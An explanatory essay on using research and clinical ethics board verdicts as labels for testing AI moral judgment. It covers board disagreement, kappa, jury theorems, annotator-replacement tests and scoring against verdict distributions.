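# Ethics board verdicts as labels for evaluating machine moral judgment

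## What ethics boards decide and how far they disagree

An ethics board is a body or service that gives ethical verdicts for an institution. Research ethics committees decide whether a proposed study on people may go ahead, and clinical ethics services advise on the treatment of individual patients. Both deal with real cases and leave a written record, so their verdicts are an obvious source of material for testing an AI model's moral judgment. The tester gives the model a case that a board has already judged, asks for a verdict and compares the two. But boards often reach different verdicts on the same case, and the tester then has to decide what counts as the right answer.

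### Research ethics committees

In most countries, a clinical study cannot lawfully start until a committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, has approved it. Members read the study protocol and the consent forms and information sheets meant for participants, then discuss them at a meeting. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes the process in England. Each committee has up to eighteen members, including medical professionals and lay people, and meets about once a month for four hours to review roughly six studies. Researchers can attend to answer questions, and a staff member later turns the minutes into a letter.

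The letter carries the verdict, the formal outcome that the committee gives on the application. The Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*, which covers the year to March 2024, distinguishes four:

- **Favourable:** no ethical issues remain and the researchers need change nothing.
- **Favourable with conditions:** the researchers must make small, specific changes, which the committee does not need to see again.
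- **Provisional:** the committee wants ethical issues addressed, or more information, before it decides.
- **Unfavourable:** the study has significant, unresolved ethical issues.

Most first verdicts are provisional. Outside drug trials, the English committees gave a provisional opinion to 70% of the applications that went to a full meeting that year. For drug trials, the first verdict can only be provisional, because the applicant has to receive the committee's decision and the medicines regulator's decision together. Of the 608 drug trials that the same report follows past that stage, 574 ended with a favourable opinion and 27 with an unfavourable one. A provisional opinion therefore usually leads to approval once the applicant has fixed the problems the committee raised, though this isn't certain when the opinion is given. A tester who uses committee verdicts should say whether they are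 first or final ones, since the two can easily differ for the same study.

### Clinical ethics consultants

A clinical ethics consultant helps when doctors, patients or relatives are unsure or disagree about what to do. The consultant may work alone or for a hospital's ethics committee. The consultant typically reads the patient's chart, talks separately with the care team, the patient and the family, sometimes meets with everyone together, and then writes an analysis with recommendations.

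Those recommendations are not binding. According to the American Medical Association's *Ethics consultations* (2022), consultants should act as advisers and educators rather than decision makers, and neither patients nor doctors have to accept their advice, though doctors who reject it should explain why. Some consultants only identify which options are ethically permissible, while others recommend one. The case series *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* covers 27 consultations, of which 21 ended in a recommendation that everyone involved accepted. Thirteen of the 21 favoured starting or continuing treatment, sometimes with a time limit or a date for reconsidering, and seven favoured limiting it. The remaining one gave different answers for different prognoses.

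Clinical verdicts are harder to use in a test than committee verdicts. A sound clinical opinion may be that any of three courses is acceptable, which leaves the test without a single correct answer.

### Verdicts as labels

A label is the answer that a tester attaches to a test case and scores the model against. A tester who uses a board's verdict as the label assumes that it is a reasonable stand-in for the right answer. There is little outside evidence to check that assumption or to show which boards tend to decide well. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 empirical studies of research ethics review. Sixteen of these discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none gave an explicit working definition of either. The review also found no controlled trials of review procedures.

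Studies that put one case before several boards are useful because they show a tester whether the boards agree. It matters little whose verdict becomes the label if nearly all the boards gave the same one, but if they split, a model can lose marks for an answer that a respectable board also gave.

### Eighteen applications before three committees

The most useful of these studies for the tester is *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006). The three committees of one English health authority (Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland) reviewed the same 18 applications between February 2004 and February 2005. For each application, one committee took the lead, and the applicant received only that committee's letter. The other two reviewed the same papers as a "dummy", mixed in with the ordinary business of the meeting. Members had agreed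 to take part in the project, but nobody told them which applications were dummies, although they may sometimes have guessed. Each committee led on six applications and reviewed the other twelve as dummies.

Angell, who worked as the committees' administrator, chose the applications to cover different types of study and both new and experienced applicants. The verdicts available at the time were favourable, provisional, unfavourable and "outside remit", meaning that the application was not one for the committee to judge. Here is what the three research ethics committees (RECs) decided, with applications that drew the same set of verdicts on one line:

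| Application numbers | How many | REC1 | REC2 | REC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 11, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 10 | Provisional | Provisional | Provisional |
| 2 | 1 | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| 7, 10, 13 | 3 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable |
| 6 | 1 | Provisional | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| 8 | 1 | Provisional | Provisional | Favourable |
| 12 | 1 | Provisional | Outside remit | Provisional |
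| 9 | 1 | Unfavourable | Outside remit | Provisional |

All three committees gave the same verdict on 11 of the 18 applications. Two of the three agreed on six others, and all three differed on application 9. REC3 gave five unfavourable verdicts, while the other two committees gave two each. REC3 also gave the only favourable verdict. The committees were unanimous on five of the six studies that only measured outcomes or processes, four of the seven qualitative studies, and two of the five studies that intervened in patients' care.

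If a tester used only REC1's verdicts as labels, REC2 would score 15 out of 18 and REC3 would score 12. A respondent who answered "provisional" every time without reading the files would score 16.

That last number is why raw agreement is a poor guide here. When one verdict is so common, two committees will often match by luck. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Its formula is

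κ = (O − C) / (1 − C)

where O is the share of comparisons in which the boards actually agreed and C is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce.

Angell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.286, which can be reconstructed from the table. They first grouped the single favourable verdict with the provisional ones, which makes application 8 unanimous. Three committees give three pairs of verdicts per application, or 54 pairs across the 18 applications. The twelve unanimous applications contribute 36 agreeing pairs, the five on which two committees matched (6, 7, 10, 12 and 13) contribute one each, and application 9 contributes none. The observed agreement, O, is therefore 41/54, or 0.759.

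For C, take all 54 individual verdicts together: 43 provisional, 9 unfavourable and 2 outside remit. Two verdicts drawn at random from that pool will match with probability

(43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)² = 0.663

Kappa is then (0.759 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663), or about 0.285, which differs from the published figure by 0.001. The committees agreed about three quarters of the time, but chance alone would have produced agreement about two thirds of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore a bit more than a quarter of the maximum possible. If the favourable verdict had stayed a separate category, kappa would have been 0.24.

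The kappa of 0.286 is weak evidence of how far the committees agree, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, a range that includes both no real agreement and a good deal of it. The paper notes that the sample is small and that kappa is hard to interpret when most verdicts fall in one category. Most of this kappa value depends on one application out of 18, Application 2, the only one that all three committees rejected. If all three had called it provisional instead, they would have agreed exactly as often, but kappa would have dropped to about 0.08 because chance agreement would have risen. The count of 11 unanimous cases out of 18 is easier to interpret, but it can't be taken as a national rate, because one person picked these applications for variety, in one part of England, more than twenty years ago.

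### One study before many committees

Three committees are too few to show how opinion divides on a single case. That takes a dozen or more boards reviewing the same application, which the English system has arranged repeatedly since 2008 through its Shared Ethical Debate exercises (ShEDs). The organisers send a real application that has already been through the system to around twenty committees and compare their minutes.

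Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises, in which no committee approved the study outright. In ShED 19, fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections; nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. In ShED 20, twenty committees reviewed a feasibility study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents; fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one.

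Two features of the design make these counts hard to compare with ordinary verdicts. The committees knew that they were taking part in an exercise, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some overdid the review as a result while others had oddly little to say. The committees also could not question the researchers, so concerns that a two-minute answer would normally settle stayed on the record. Trace and Kolstoe think the final decisions would probably have been different if the two sides had been able to talk.

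For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) submitted an identical application to twelve UK committees as though each were the only one reviewing it. The application was for WHEAT, a trial in premature babies that compares two common practices, stopping milk feeds during a blood transfusion and continuing them. The Health Research Authority had asked 88 committees in advance whether they would join a blinded exercise, and 27 had agreed. Members of the twelve committees did not know that this application was part of the exercise. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicate submission, and the authority told them about the exercise in confidence so that the members would remain unaware.

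Gale and colleagues attended six of the meetings and were available by telephone for the rest. One committee refused outright, and the other eleven asked for written replies. The researchers standardised their answers so that every committee had the same information. They accepted minor requests but defended the four design features that they wanted to test. In the end, nine committees gave a favourable opinion. The other three gave an unfavourable one because of the plan to enrol babies unless the parents opted out.

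On this trial, the committees still disagreed after the correspondence. Their disagreement was also clearer, because no "provisional" verdicts remained and they had split nine to three on whether the trial was acceptable.

### Newer exercises

England no longer collects this evidence in the same form. In late 2023 the Health Research Authority replaced the committee exercise with an online survey of individual members, partly because the old format took up too much meeting time and the reports came back too late. In the first trial, 207 members took part in a survey on payments to young people in research. The sample is bigger, but the survey collects members' opinions rather than board verdicts, and its stated aim is now to build a consensus.

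Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025), in *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity Report on Findings*, modelled their Australian study on the ShEDs. They invited all 188 registered committees for which they had contact details to review a mock application. The fictional researchers wanted to reuse parents' answers about their quality of life from an old trial in very premature babies. Each board received one of two versions, identical except for the consent form in the original trial. In one version, the form had asked parents to agree to future research. In the other, it had not mentioned future research, and the researchers were asking the board to waive consent.

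Eighteen boards sent back a record of their review. Of the six that saw the version with consent, two approved it, two refused it and two asked for changes or more information. Of the twelve that saw the version that did not mention consent, none approved it, two refused it and ten asked for changes or more information. Despite these disagreements, every participating board expressed some confidence that its decision was consistent with what other boards would decide.

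CT:IQ, the clinical trials organisation behind the study, concludes in its *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity Executive Summary* that boards were "significantly less likely" to approve outright when the consent form was silent. The sample is too small to support "significantly". If the only two approvals had fallen at random among the eighteen boards, both would have landed in the six-board group with the consent clause about one time in ten. The boards were also self-selected. Of the 34 that expressed interest, 16 dropped out, mostly from the group with the clause.

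Agreement in exercises like these can be measured by the probability that two participating boards, drawn at random, gave the same verdict. This is simpler than kappa, which does not help here because it needs a spread of cases to estimate how often boards would agree by chance.

| Exercise | Boards | Members knew which case was the test | Researchers could reply | Approved | Provisional or changes | Refused | Two boards agree |
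|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShED 19 | 15 | Yes | No | 0 | 9 | 6 | 49% |
| ShED 20 | 20 | Yes | No | 0 | 15 | 5 | 61% |
| WHEAT (final verdicts) | 12 | No | Yes | 9 | 0 | 3 | 59% |
| Australia, consent to future research | 6 | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Australia, consent form silent | 12 | Yes | No | 0 | 10 | 2 | 70% |

All five figures are lower than the 72% of pairs that matched, before any grouping, in the table of 18 applications. One likely reason is the choice of cases. Warren and colleagues built known difficulties into their application to provoke discussion, Gale and colleagues built their trial around features they expected committees to query, and Trace and Kolstoe call the herbal medicine study particularly contentious. Ordinary applications probably divide boards less.

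Ethics boards can all approve an unremarkable study and still differ in how they classify and review it. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, collected the review documents for an observational study of brain injury at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. No board rejected the study. Fourteen countries classed it as observational, France and Hungary classed it as interventional, and the Netherlands and Serbia put it somewhere in between. Boards in eight countries gave their first approval after one round of review, while four countries needed three. Full approval took between one day and 535 days, depending on the site. The review procedure partly explains the unanimity, since boards with objections sent the protocol back for answers or changes until they could approve it. Labelling this case "approve" would match every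 board's final decision but omit the earlier objections.

### The same patient before many consultants

Evidence on clinical ethics is thinner, and it comes from individuals answering questionnaires instead of services handling cases. The clearest example is a 1993 survey, which Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed up in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness, and may survive for years with tube feeding and other support. The original survey had 154 subjects at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, and the response rate was 77%. Most respondents sat on ethics committees, and 62% worked as ethics consultants.

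The respondents read seven short descriptions of such a patient and said what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment in each case. The descriptions differed in what the family wanted and in what the patient had asked for in an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes in case they can no longer express them.

The respondents broadly agreed on one description out of seven. When the family agreed with the patient's directive to stop, 93% recommended stopping all life-prolonging treatment. Answers to the other six varied considerably. The patient's wishes influenced the answers, but no respondent followed the directive in every case. Respondents were also influenced by the family's wishes, the law, the use of scarce resources, and what they would want for themselves in that condition.

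That last influence is a problem for using a single consultant's opinion as a label, because the label would partly record one person's feelings about tube feeding. However, the survey excluded most of a consultant's usual work. The consultants could not talk to the family or the nurses, or debate the case with colleagues. A real consultation might narrow the differences, as correspondence did for some of the objections to WHEAT, but the survey could not test this.

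Newer work on consultants looks at their sources more than their recommendations. In *On what grounds*, Turner, Brummett and Salter asked American consultants and ethics teachers which references they rely on and found very little overlap, even between people addressing the same topic. The 95 respondents named 451 different references, according to Kusterbeck's article on the survey. Turner and her colleagues leave open whether people who cite different texts also give different advice.

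### Four ways to score a model

A tester who has several boards' verdicts on each case can score a model in four ways. The tester can use the majority verdict as the label and mark the model correct when it gives the same answer as more than half of the boards. The tester can also have the model state how probable each verdict is, then score those probabilities against the verdict distribution, which is the share of boards that gave each verdict. A more cautious tester can keep only the convergent cases, on which all or nearly all of the boards gave the same verdict. Finally, the tester can ignore the verdicts and score the model's reasons by checking whether it raises the concerns that the boards raised.

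## The case for scoring against the majority verdict

The majority label is the easiest of the four to use. It gives each case one right answer, so anyone can compare two models by the percentage of cases each gets right. Using the majority may also reduce errors. A single board can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the case. The one member who understands the statistics may be away, or the meeting may be running late and nobody reads the consent form closely. Another board will probably make such mistakes on different cases. If most mistakes are like this, they will tend to cancel out when many boards judge the same file, and the majority will be right more often than a typical board.

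### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical version of this argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) reviews it and its later refinements. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability p of choosing correctly and p is above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

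For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take three boards that are each right with probability 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With fifteen boards the figure is about 95%. But the effect reverses if p is below one half. When each board is right with probability 0.4, a majority of fifteen is right only about 21% of the time.

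Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Anyone who thinks a particular ethical question has no single right answer can't use the theorem to defend a label for it. Nobody knows p, the probability that a member judges correctly, for ethics boards either. Trained people who have read the file are unlikely to do worse than chance on applications in general. It is more plausible that they do worse than chance on some kinds of application, such as an unfamiliar design that makes almost every board overcautious.

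The theorem also fits real verdicts imperfectly, because boards can choose from more than two options. Sometimes no option gets a majority, as when six Australian boards split evenly between approving, refusing and asking for changes.

### Boards that read the same file

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Angell and colleagues note that English committees aim to follow the same published guidance and work under national operating procedures. Their members may have had similar training, and in any exercise of this kind they read the same application. If the applicant leaves a risk out of the protocol, every committee is likely to miss it. If the guidance is wrong about some form of consent, the committees that follow it most closely will all make the same mistake.

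In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. They argue that in many expert panels, the latest common cause is instead a shared body of evidence. The votes may then be independent given that evidence, but adding members only makes the panel more certain of what the evidence suggests.

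A made-up example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the file and the guidance together point to the right verdict in 80% of cases and the wrong one in the rest, and each board reaches the verdict they point to with probability 5/6. Each board is then right 70% of the time, as before.

| Boards | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Sharing a file, each right 70% of the time |
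|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% | 80% |

When the boards share a file, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many boards there are. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. In the example, the boards are independent once the file is fixed, but they are not competent on every file, because each is right only one time in six on the misleading ones.

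Pooling still helps in the example, and three boards provide more than half of the possible gain, so further boards from the same national system may add little. A board that works under different guidance would do more to expose shared mistakes, though its verdicts might also differ because it applies a different law.

### Systems scored against a single answer

Testers rarely have several boards' verdicts to pool, so some have settled for one institution's answer per case. An early example is METHAD, an advisory program that Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. Its network is tiny by today's standards, with 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. The user enters twenty facts about a patient, such as how likely a treatment is to prolong life and whether the patient can make the decision. The program weighs benefit, harm and the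 patient's autonomy, then rates the treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

The team wanted METHAD to replicate the recommendations that ethics committees typically give. They took 69 cases from published casebooks. When a casebook suggested a solution, they used it as the label. Otherwise, the team's own ethicists specified what committees would most likely decide. Some labels are therefore one group's forecasts of a majority verdict rather than the results of a vote.

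Meier and colleagues trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. It agreed with the labels in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Agreement in the test cases was 92% for those about patients refusing treatment and 60% for those about futile treatment. It was 27% for mental health, but that category had only three cases.

METHAD had earlier done badly on cases in which a competent patient refuses highly beneficial treatment, such as the textbook case of a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion. Its outputs on these cases were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels, in favour of treating the patient anyway. The team added more variations in which autonomy is decisive. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, see a more general lean towards intervention, which they blame partly on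 the lack of a neutral midpoint, because an output of exactly 0.5 counts as advice to treat. Given this lean, the overall 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the labels favoured treatment. If three quarters did, a program that always recommended treatment would have done as well.

A more recent test uses cases from the forum of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), where journal editors present anonymised cases and receive collective advice. In *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026) gave twelve of the forum's 2020 authorship cases to two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, using three styles of prompt. The researchers rated the answers themselves. Both models averaged about 4 on a five-point scale of similarity to the forum's conclusion. Each model had a major disagreement with the forum in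 8% of cases, and DeepSeek had minor disagreements in another 8%.

These are good results for the models, but the forum does not always give a single answer. One case concerned a COVID-19 paper whose data source was under suspicion at other journals. One suggestion was that the editor should not hold up the review, and another was to ask the authors to wait until the investigation had finished. A model could follow one piece of advice and contradict the other, and its score would depend on how the raters summed up the discussion.

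*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, 2025) compares three models with a real majority vote, although the voters were five physicians, not an ethics board. The physicians answered yes or no to 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy. ChatGPT-4o matched the majority on 27 cases, Llama 3.1 on 26, and Gemini 1.5 on 22. Gemini's kappa was 0, meaning it agreed with the majority no more often than expected by chance.

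The researchers then reworked the prompts until the number of disagreements stopped falling, and the three models reached 38 to 40 matches each. But they used the same 44 cases, and some of the new wording hinted strongly at the expected answer, so the higher scores partly reflect the questioner's knowledge of the verdicts. In one case, a teacher brings in a nine-year-old with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed, but no when the reworked prompt asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority".

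### What a constant answer scores

Three English committees reviewed the same 18 applications. A program that always answers "provisional" would match REC1's verdicts more often than either of the other committees did. Every application except number 9 has a majority verdict, which is "provisional" for fifteen and "unfavourable" for two. The program would also match 15 of these 17 majority verdicts, while the third committee (REC3) matches 13.

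Balanced accuracy, one of two common scores that correct for this, is the match rate calculated separately for each label, then averaged. REC3 matched 11 of the 15 provisional labels and both unfavourable ones, so its balanced accuracy is (11/15 + 2/2) / 2, or 0.87. The constant program matches every label of one kind and none of the other, so it scores 0.5.

Kappa can also measure one respondent's agreement with the labels, with chance agreement calculated from how often each verdict appears in the two sets. On these 17 applications, REC3 gave 11 provisional verdicts, 5 unfavourable and 1 favourable. Chance agreement with the labels is (15 × 11 + 2 × 5) / 17², or 0.606, and actual agreement is 13/17, or 0.765, so kappa is 0.40. For the constant program, actual and chance agreement are equal, so kappa is 0.

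| Respondent | Matches out of 17 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC1 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| REC2 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| REC3 | 13 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Always "provisional" | 15 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both scores correctly rank the constant program last, but they rank the committees differently. REC3 is ahead of REC1 on balanced accuracy and well behind it on kappa. REC1 missed one of the two unfavourable labels, and balanced accuracy weights that application as heavily as seven and a half provisional ones. REC3 caught both but also refused three studies that the other committees did not, which kappa penalises more heavily. A tester should report both scores, along with the match rate for each verdict. Collecting more cases that boards refused would help even more, since two are too few to provide much information under any formula.

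### Leaving one board out

The boards' scores in the table are still inflated, because each board helped set the labels and its own vote sometimes decided the majority. A leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage by scoring both the model and one board against the verdicts of the other boards.

The first two committees agree on 15 applications. REC3 matches 11 of these, and the constant answer matches 14. The other two committees can take their turn in the same way:

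| Committee left out | Cases on which the other two agree | Committee matches | "Provisional" matches | Committee's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REC1 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.75 |
| REC2 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 0.95 |
| REC3 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 0.86 |

Over all 39 comparisons, the committees match 33 times and the constant answer of "provisional" matches 35 times, so the constant answer has the higher accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in every row, again below the committees'. The committees' balanced accuracies are unreliable, however. REC3's 0.86 depends on application 2, the only one of its 15 with an unfavourable label. If REC3 had called that one provisional too, its balanced accuracy would have been 0.36.

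Even so, the leave-one-out comparison gives a tester a human standard for the same task, which a bare score does not. A model that agreed with the first two committees on 12 of their 15 shared verdicts would have an accuracy of 80%. That is higher than the 73% a real committee achieved, though it might seem mediocre without the comparison.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They wanted to know when a researcher can justify using a language model in place of annotators, the people who label data. With ethics boards as the annotators, the procedure is as follows:

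1. Leave out one board. For each case, work out what share of the remaining boards the model matches, and what share the left-out board matches.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the left-out board's, and how often the board's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the board's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts.
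4. Repeat this for every board, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the boards.

They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. They also prove that a judge who always gives the majority vote gets the best possible score under this matching measure, and does at least as well as every left-out annotator on every case. This proof is close to a formal version of the case for majority labels.

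Calderon and colleagues point out that the basic test has the same weakness as accuracy, in that a constant answer can do well. In one of their datasets, the majority label was the top score for 89% of items, and a model that always gave the top score would pass because it would tie so often. A constant answer of "provisional" also passes with the English committees. Whichever committee is left out, "provisional" is at least as close to the other two as the left-out committee is on 17 of the 18 applications. The left-out committee is at least as close as "provisional" on 17, 16 or 14 applications, depending on the committee. With ε at 0.2, "provisional" therefore beats all three committees, although 18 cases are fewer than the test requires.

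They correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the few refusals count for as much in total as the many provisional verdicts. Among the 15 applications on which REC1 and REC2 agree, the constant answer does at least as well as REC3 on 93% before weighting, and REC3 does at least as well as the constant answer on 73%. After weighting, the figures are 50% and 86%, so the constant answer no longer beats REC3.

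This test needs the same annotators on every case, which is hard to arrange with boards. The English exercises sent each application to a different group of committees. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for the same annotators. Its test repeatedly draws a small panel of human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks whether the panel's agreement, corrected for chance, falls by more than a set margin. The default margin allows disagreement to rise by a tenth.

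Always answering "provisional" does badly here. If that answer replaces the verdict of one randomly chosen committee on each of the 18 applications, the share of matching pairs rises slightly on average, from 72% to 76%, but kappa drops from 0.24 to about 0.08, twice the drop the margin allows.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including Scruples, which contains people's moral judgments of everyday situations. The human judges' agreement with each other on Scruples was 0.38 on a scale similar to kappa. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.45, while replacing one with the small model Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.08. A strong model can therefore be closer to the common view than a typical human judge, at least on everyday morality.

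The recommended minimum for a reliable result is about 100 items and human agreement of 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below 0.1. The English committees' agreement is only just high enough, with a very wide margin of error, and 18 applications are far too few. A majority-label test of ethics boards would need roughly five times as many shared cases.

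### Whether a model can surpass its labels

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) raise a different objection in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, a commentary on METHAD. They argue that a program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best emulate committees, so it cannot make more accurate decisions than they do.

They contrast this with lung cancer diagnosis. A program that learns to read scans does not have to rely on what radiologists thought at the time, because doctors later found out which patients had cancer. The training data include early scans where radiologists missed the disease, so the program can learn to detect what they overlooked. Nothing comparable happens after an ethics verdict. If patients are harmed in a trial that a board approved, the harm is relevant, but the board may have made a reasonable decision and been unlucky.

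Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that an emulator could still be useful when there is no time for a proper consultation. They also consider the reply that METHAD could be trained on verdicts from many committees. This would reduce the effect of any one committee's failings, and they think the resulting program would probably be better than any individual clinician or committee.

The jury theorem supports the reply. If fifteen independent boards are each right 70% of the time, a model that has learned to give their majority verdict will be right 95% of the time on similar cases. It would be more accurate than every board it learned from, even though no later fact confirmed any of the answers. If the boards shared a file, as in the earlier example, the model would still be right 80% of the time.

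The objection still applies to the majority verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the majority label is right in 80% of cases. A model with perfect moral judgment would score only 80%, because it would contradict the label in the other 20%, while a model that copied every majority verdict, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Majority labels can show that a model has reached the level of a typical board, and a leave-one-out comparison can show that it agrees with the other boards more often than a typical board does. Neither can identify a model that is wiser than the majority, because its better answers would count as errors.

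Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also worry about hard cases. METHAD learned from rather obvious decisions, such as whether to operate on an unconscious adult who will die without surgery and will probably recover with it. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. A trade-off that is right in easy cases may be wrong in hard ones, and pooling verdicts on easy cases doesn't settle whether it is.

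They suggest training a program on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases instead. The program might then combine more considerations in a long, complicated case than a human can keep in mind at once. That may well be a better way to build an adviser, but it doesn't give testers better labels, because someone would still have to decide whether the program's answer to the complicated case was right.

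### Majorities that contradict one another

Another difficulty arises when a tester wants labels for more than the final verdict. Suppose three boards each judge whether a study's risks are acceptable and whether its consent process is adequate, and approve the study only if both answers are yes.

| | Risks acceptable? | Consent adequate? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
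| Board B | Yes | No | No |
| Board C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three boards judge the risks acceptable, two judge the consent process adequate, and two decide that the study should not go ahead. Each board is consistent in applying the rule that a study should go ahead if it passes both tests, but the majority labels together break that rule. A model that follows it can match at most two of the three labels, so it will lose a mark however well it reasons.

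This is one case of a general result. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, restate their earlier proof that no procedure for combining judgments on linked questions can meet certain minimal conditions and always give consistent results. The conditions are roughly that the procedure accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, gives every judge equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A different voting rule can avoid the problem only if it violates one of these conditions.

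Equal treatment of the questions is the easiest condition to give up. A tester could derive the verdict from the majority views on risk and consent, which makes the label "approve". Or the tester could count only the final verdicts, which makes the label "refuse", even though most boards accepted the risks and most accepted the consent process.

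## The case for scoring against the distribution of verdicts

Scoring against the distribution of verdicts avoids the contradictions that can arise between majority labels on linked questions. In the example with three boards, a model can correctly predict that two thirds accept the risks, two thirds accept the consent process and one third approve the study, and these predictions are consistent with one another.

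The distribution also keeps information that a majority label discards. Of the twelve committees that reviewed the WHEAT trial in premature babies, nine finally approved it and three refused. The majority label is "favourable", as it would be if all twelve had approved. The difference would matter to a researcher planning a similar trial, because roughly one committee in four might turn it down. It should also matter to a tester, because a model that rates WHEAT as uncontroversial has missed something about the case, and scoring against the majority label wouldn't detect the error.

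*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. It claims that persistent disagreement among experts about a label often comes from real ambiguity in the concept, and that the full set of their answers is a far better guide than any one expert's answer. On this view, the correct description of WHEAT is "contested, with most committees in favour" rather than just "favourable". A tester who thinks the three refusing committees were wrong can still use the distribution, because it describes how committees divide, whichever side is right.

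### Distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect people who disagree. In Overton pluralism, the model sets out every reasonable answer. In steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population do. A distributionally pluralistic model would approve WHEAT in about 75% of runs and refuse it in about 25%.

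They recommend that researchers compare whole distributions of answers instead of averages, but also list drawbacks. A model that copies a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Random variation is also undesirable when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled. Finally, somebody has to choose which population the model should copy.

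The evaluator must choose whether the distribution covers ethics boards in one country, all boards that work under similar law, or boards everywhere. According to *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), opinions shift over time and inequalities often shape them, so a model that copies those opinions faithfully may reproduce old exclusions while looking neutral.

Pooling verdicts from different kinds of boards can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show this in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with a small example, adapted here to boards. Suppose boards in one country approve a study 80% of the time, boards in another approve it 20% of the time, and both countries have the same number of boards. A model that swaps the two rates will still predict the overall approval rate of 50% exactly, though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each country.

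### Copying a split and stating it

A model can reflect a 9 to 3 split by giving verdicts in that ratio over many runs, as distributional pluralism requires. This tests how the model's own verdicts vary. It can also estimate what share of committees would refuse, which tests how accurately it predicts boards' decisions. A model can do well on one task and badly on the other.

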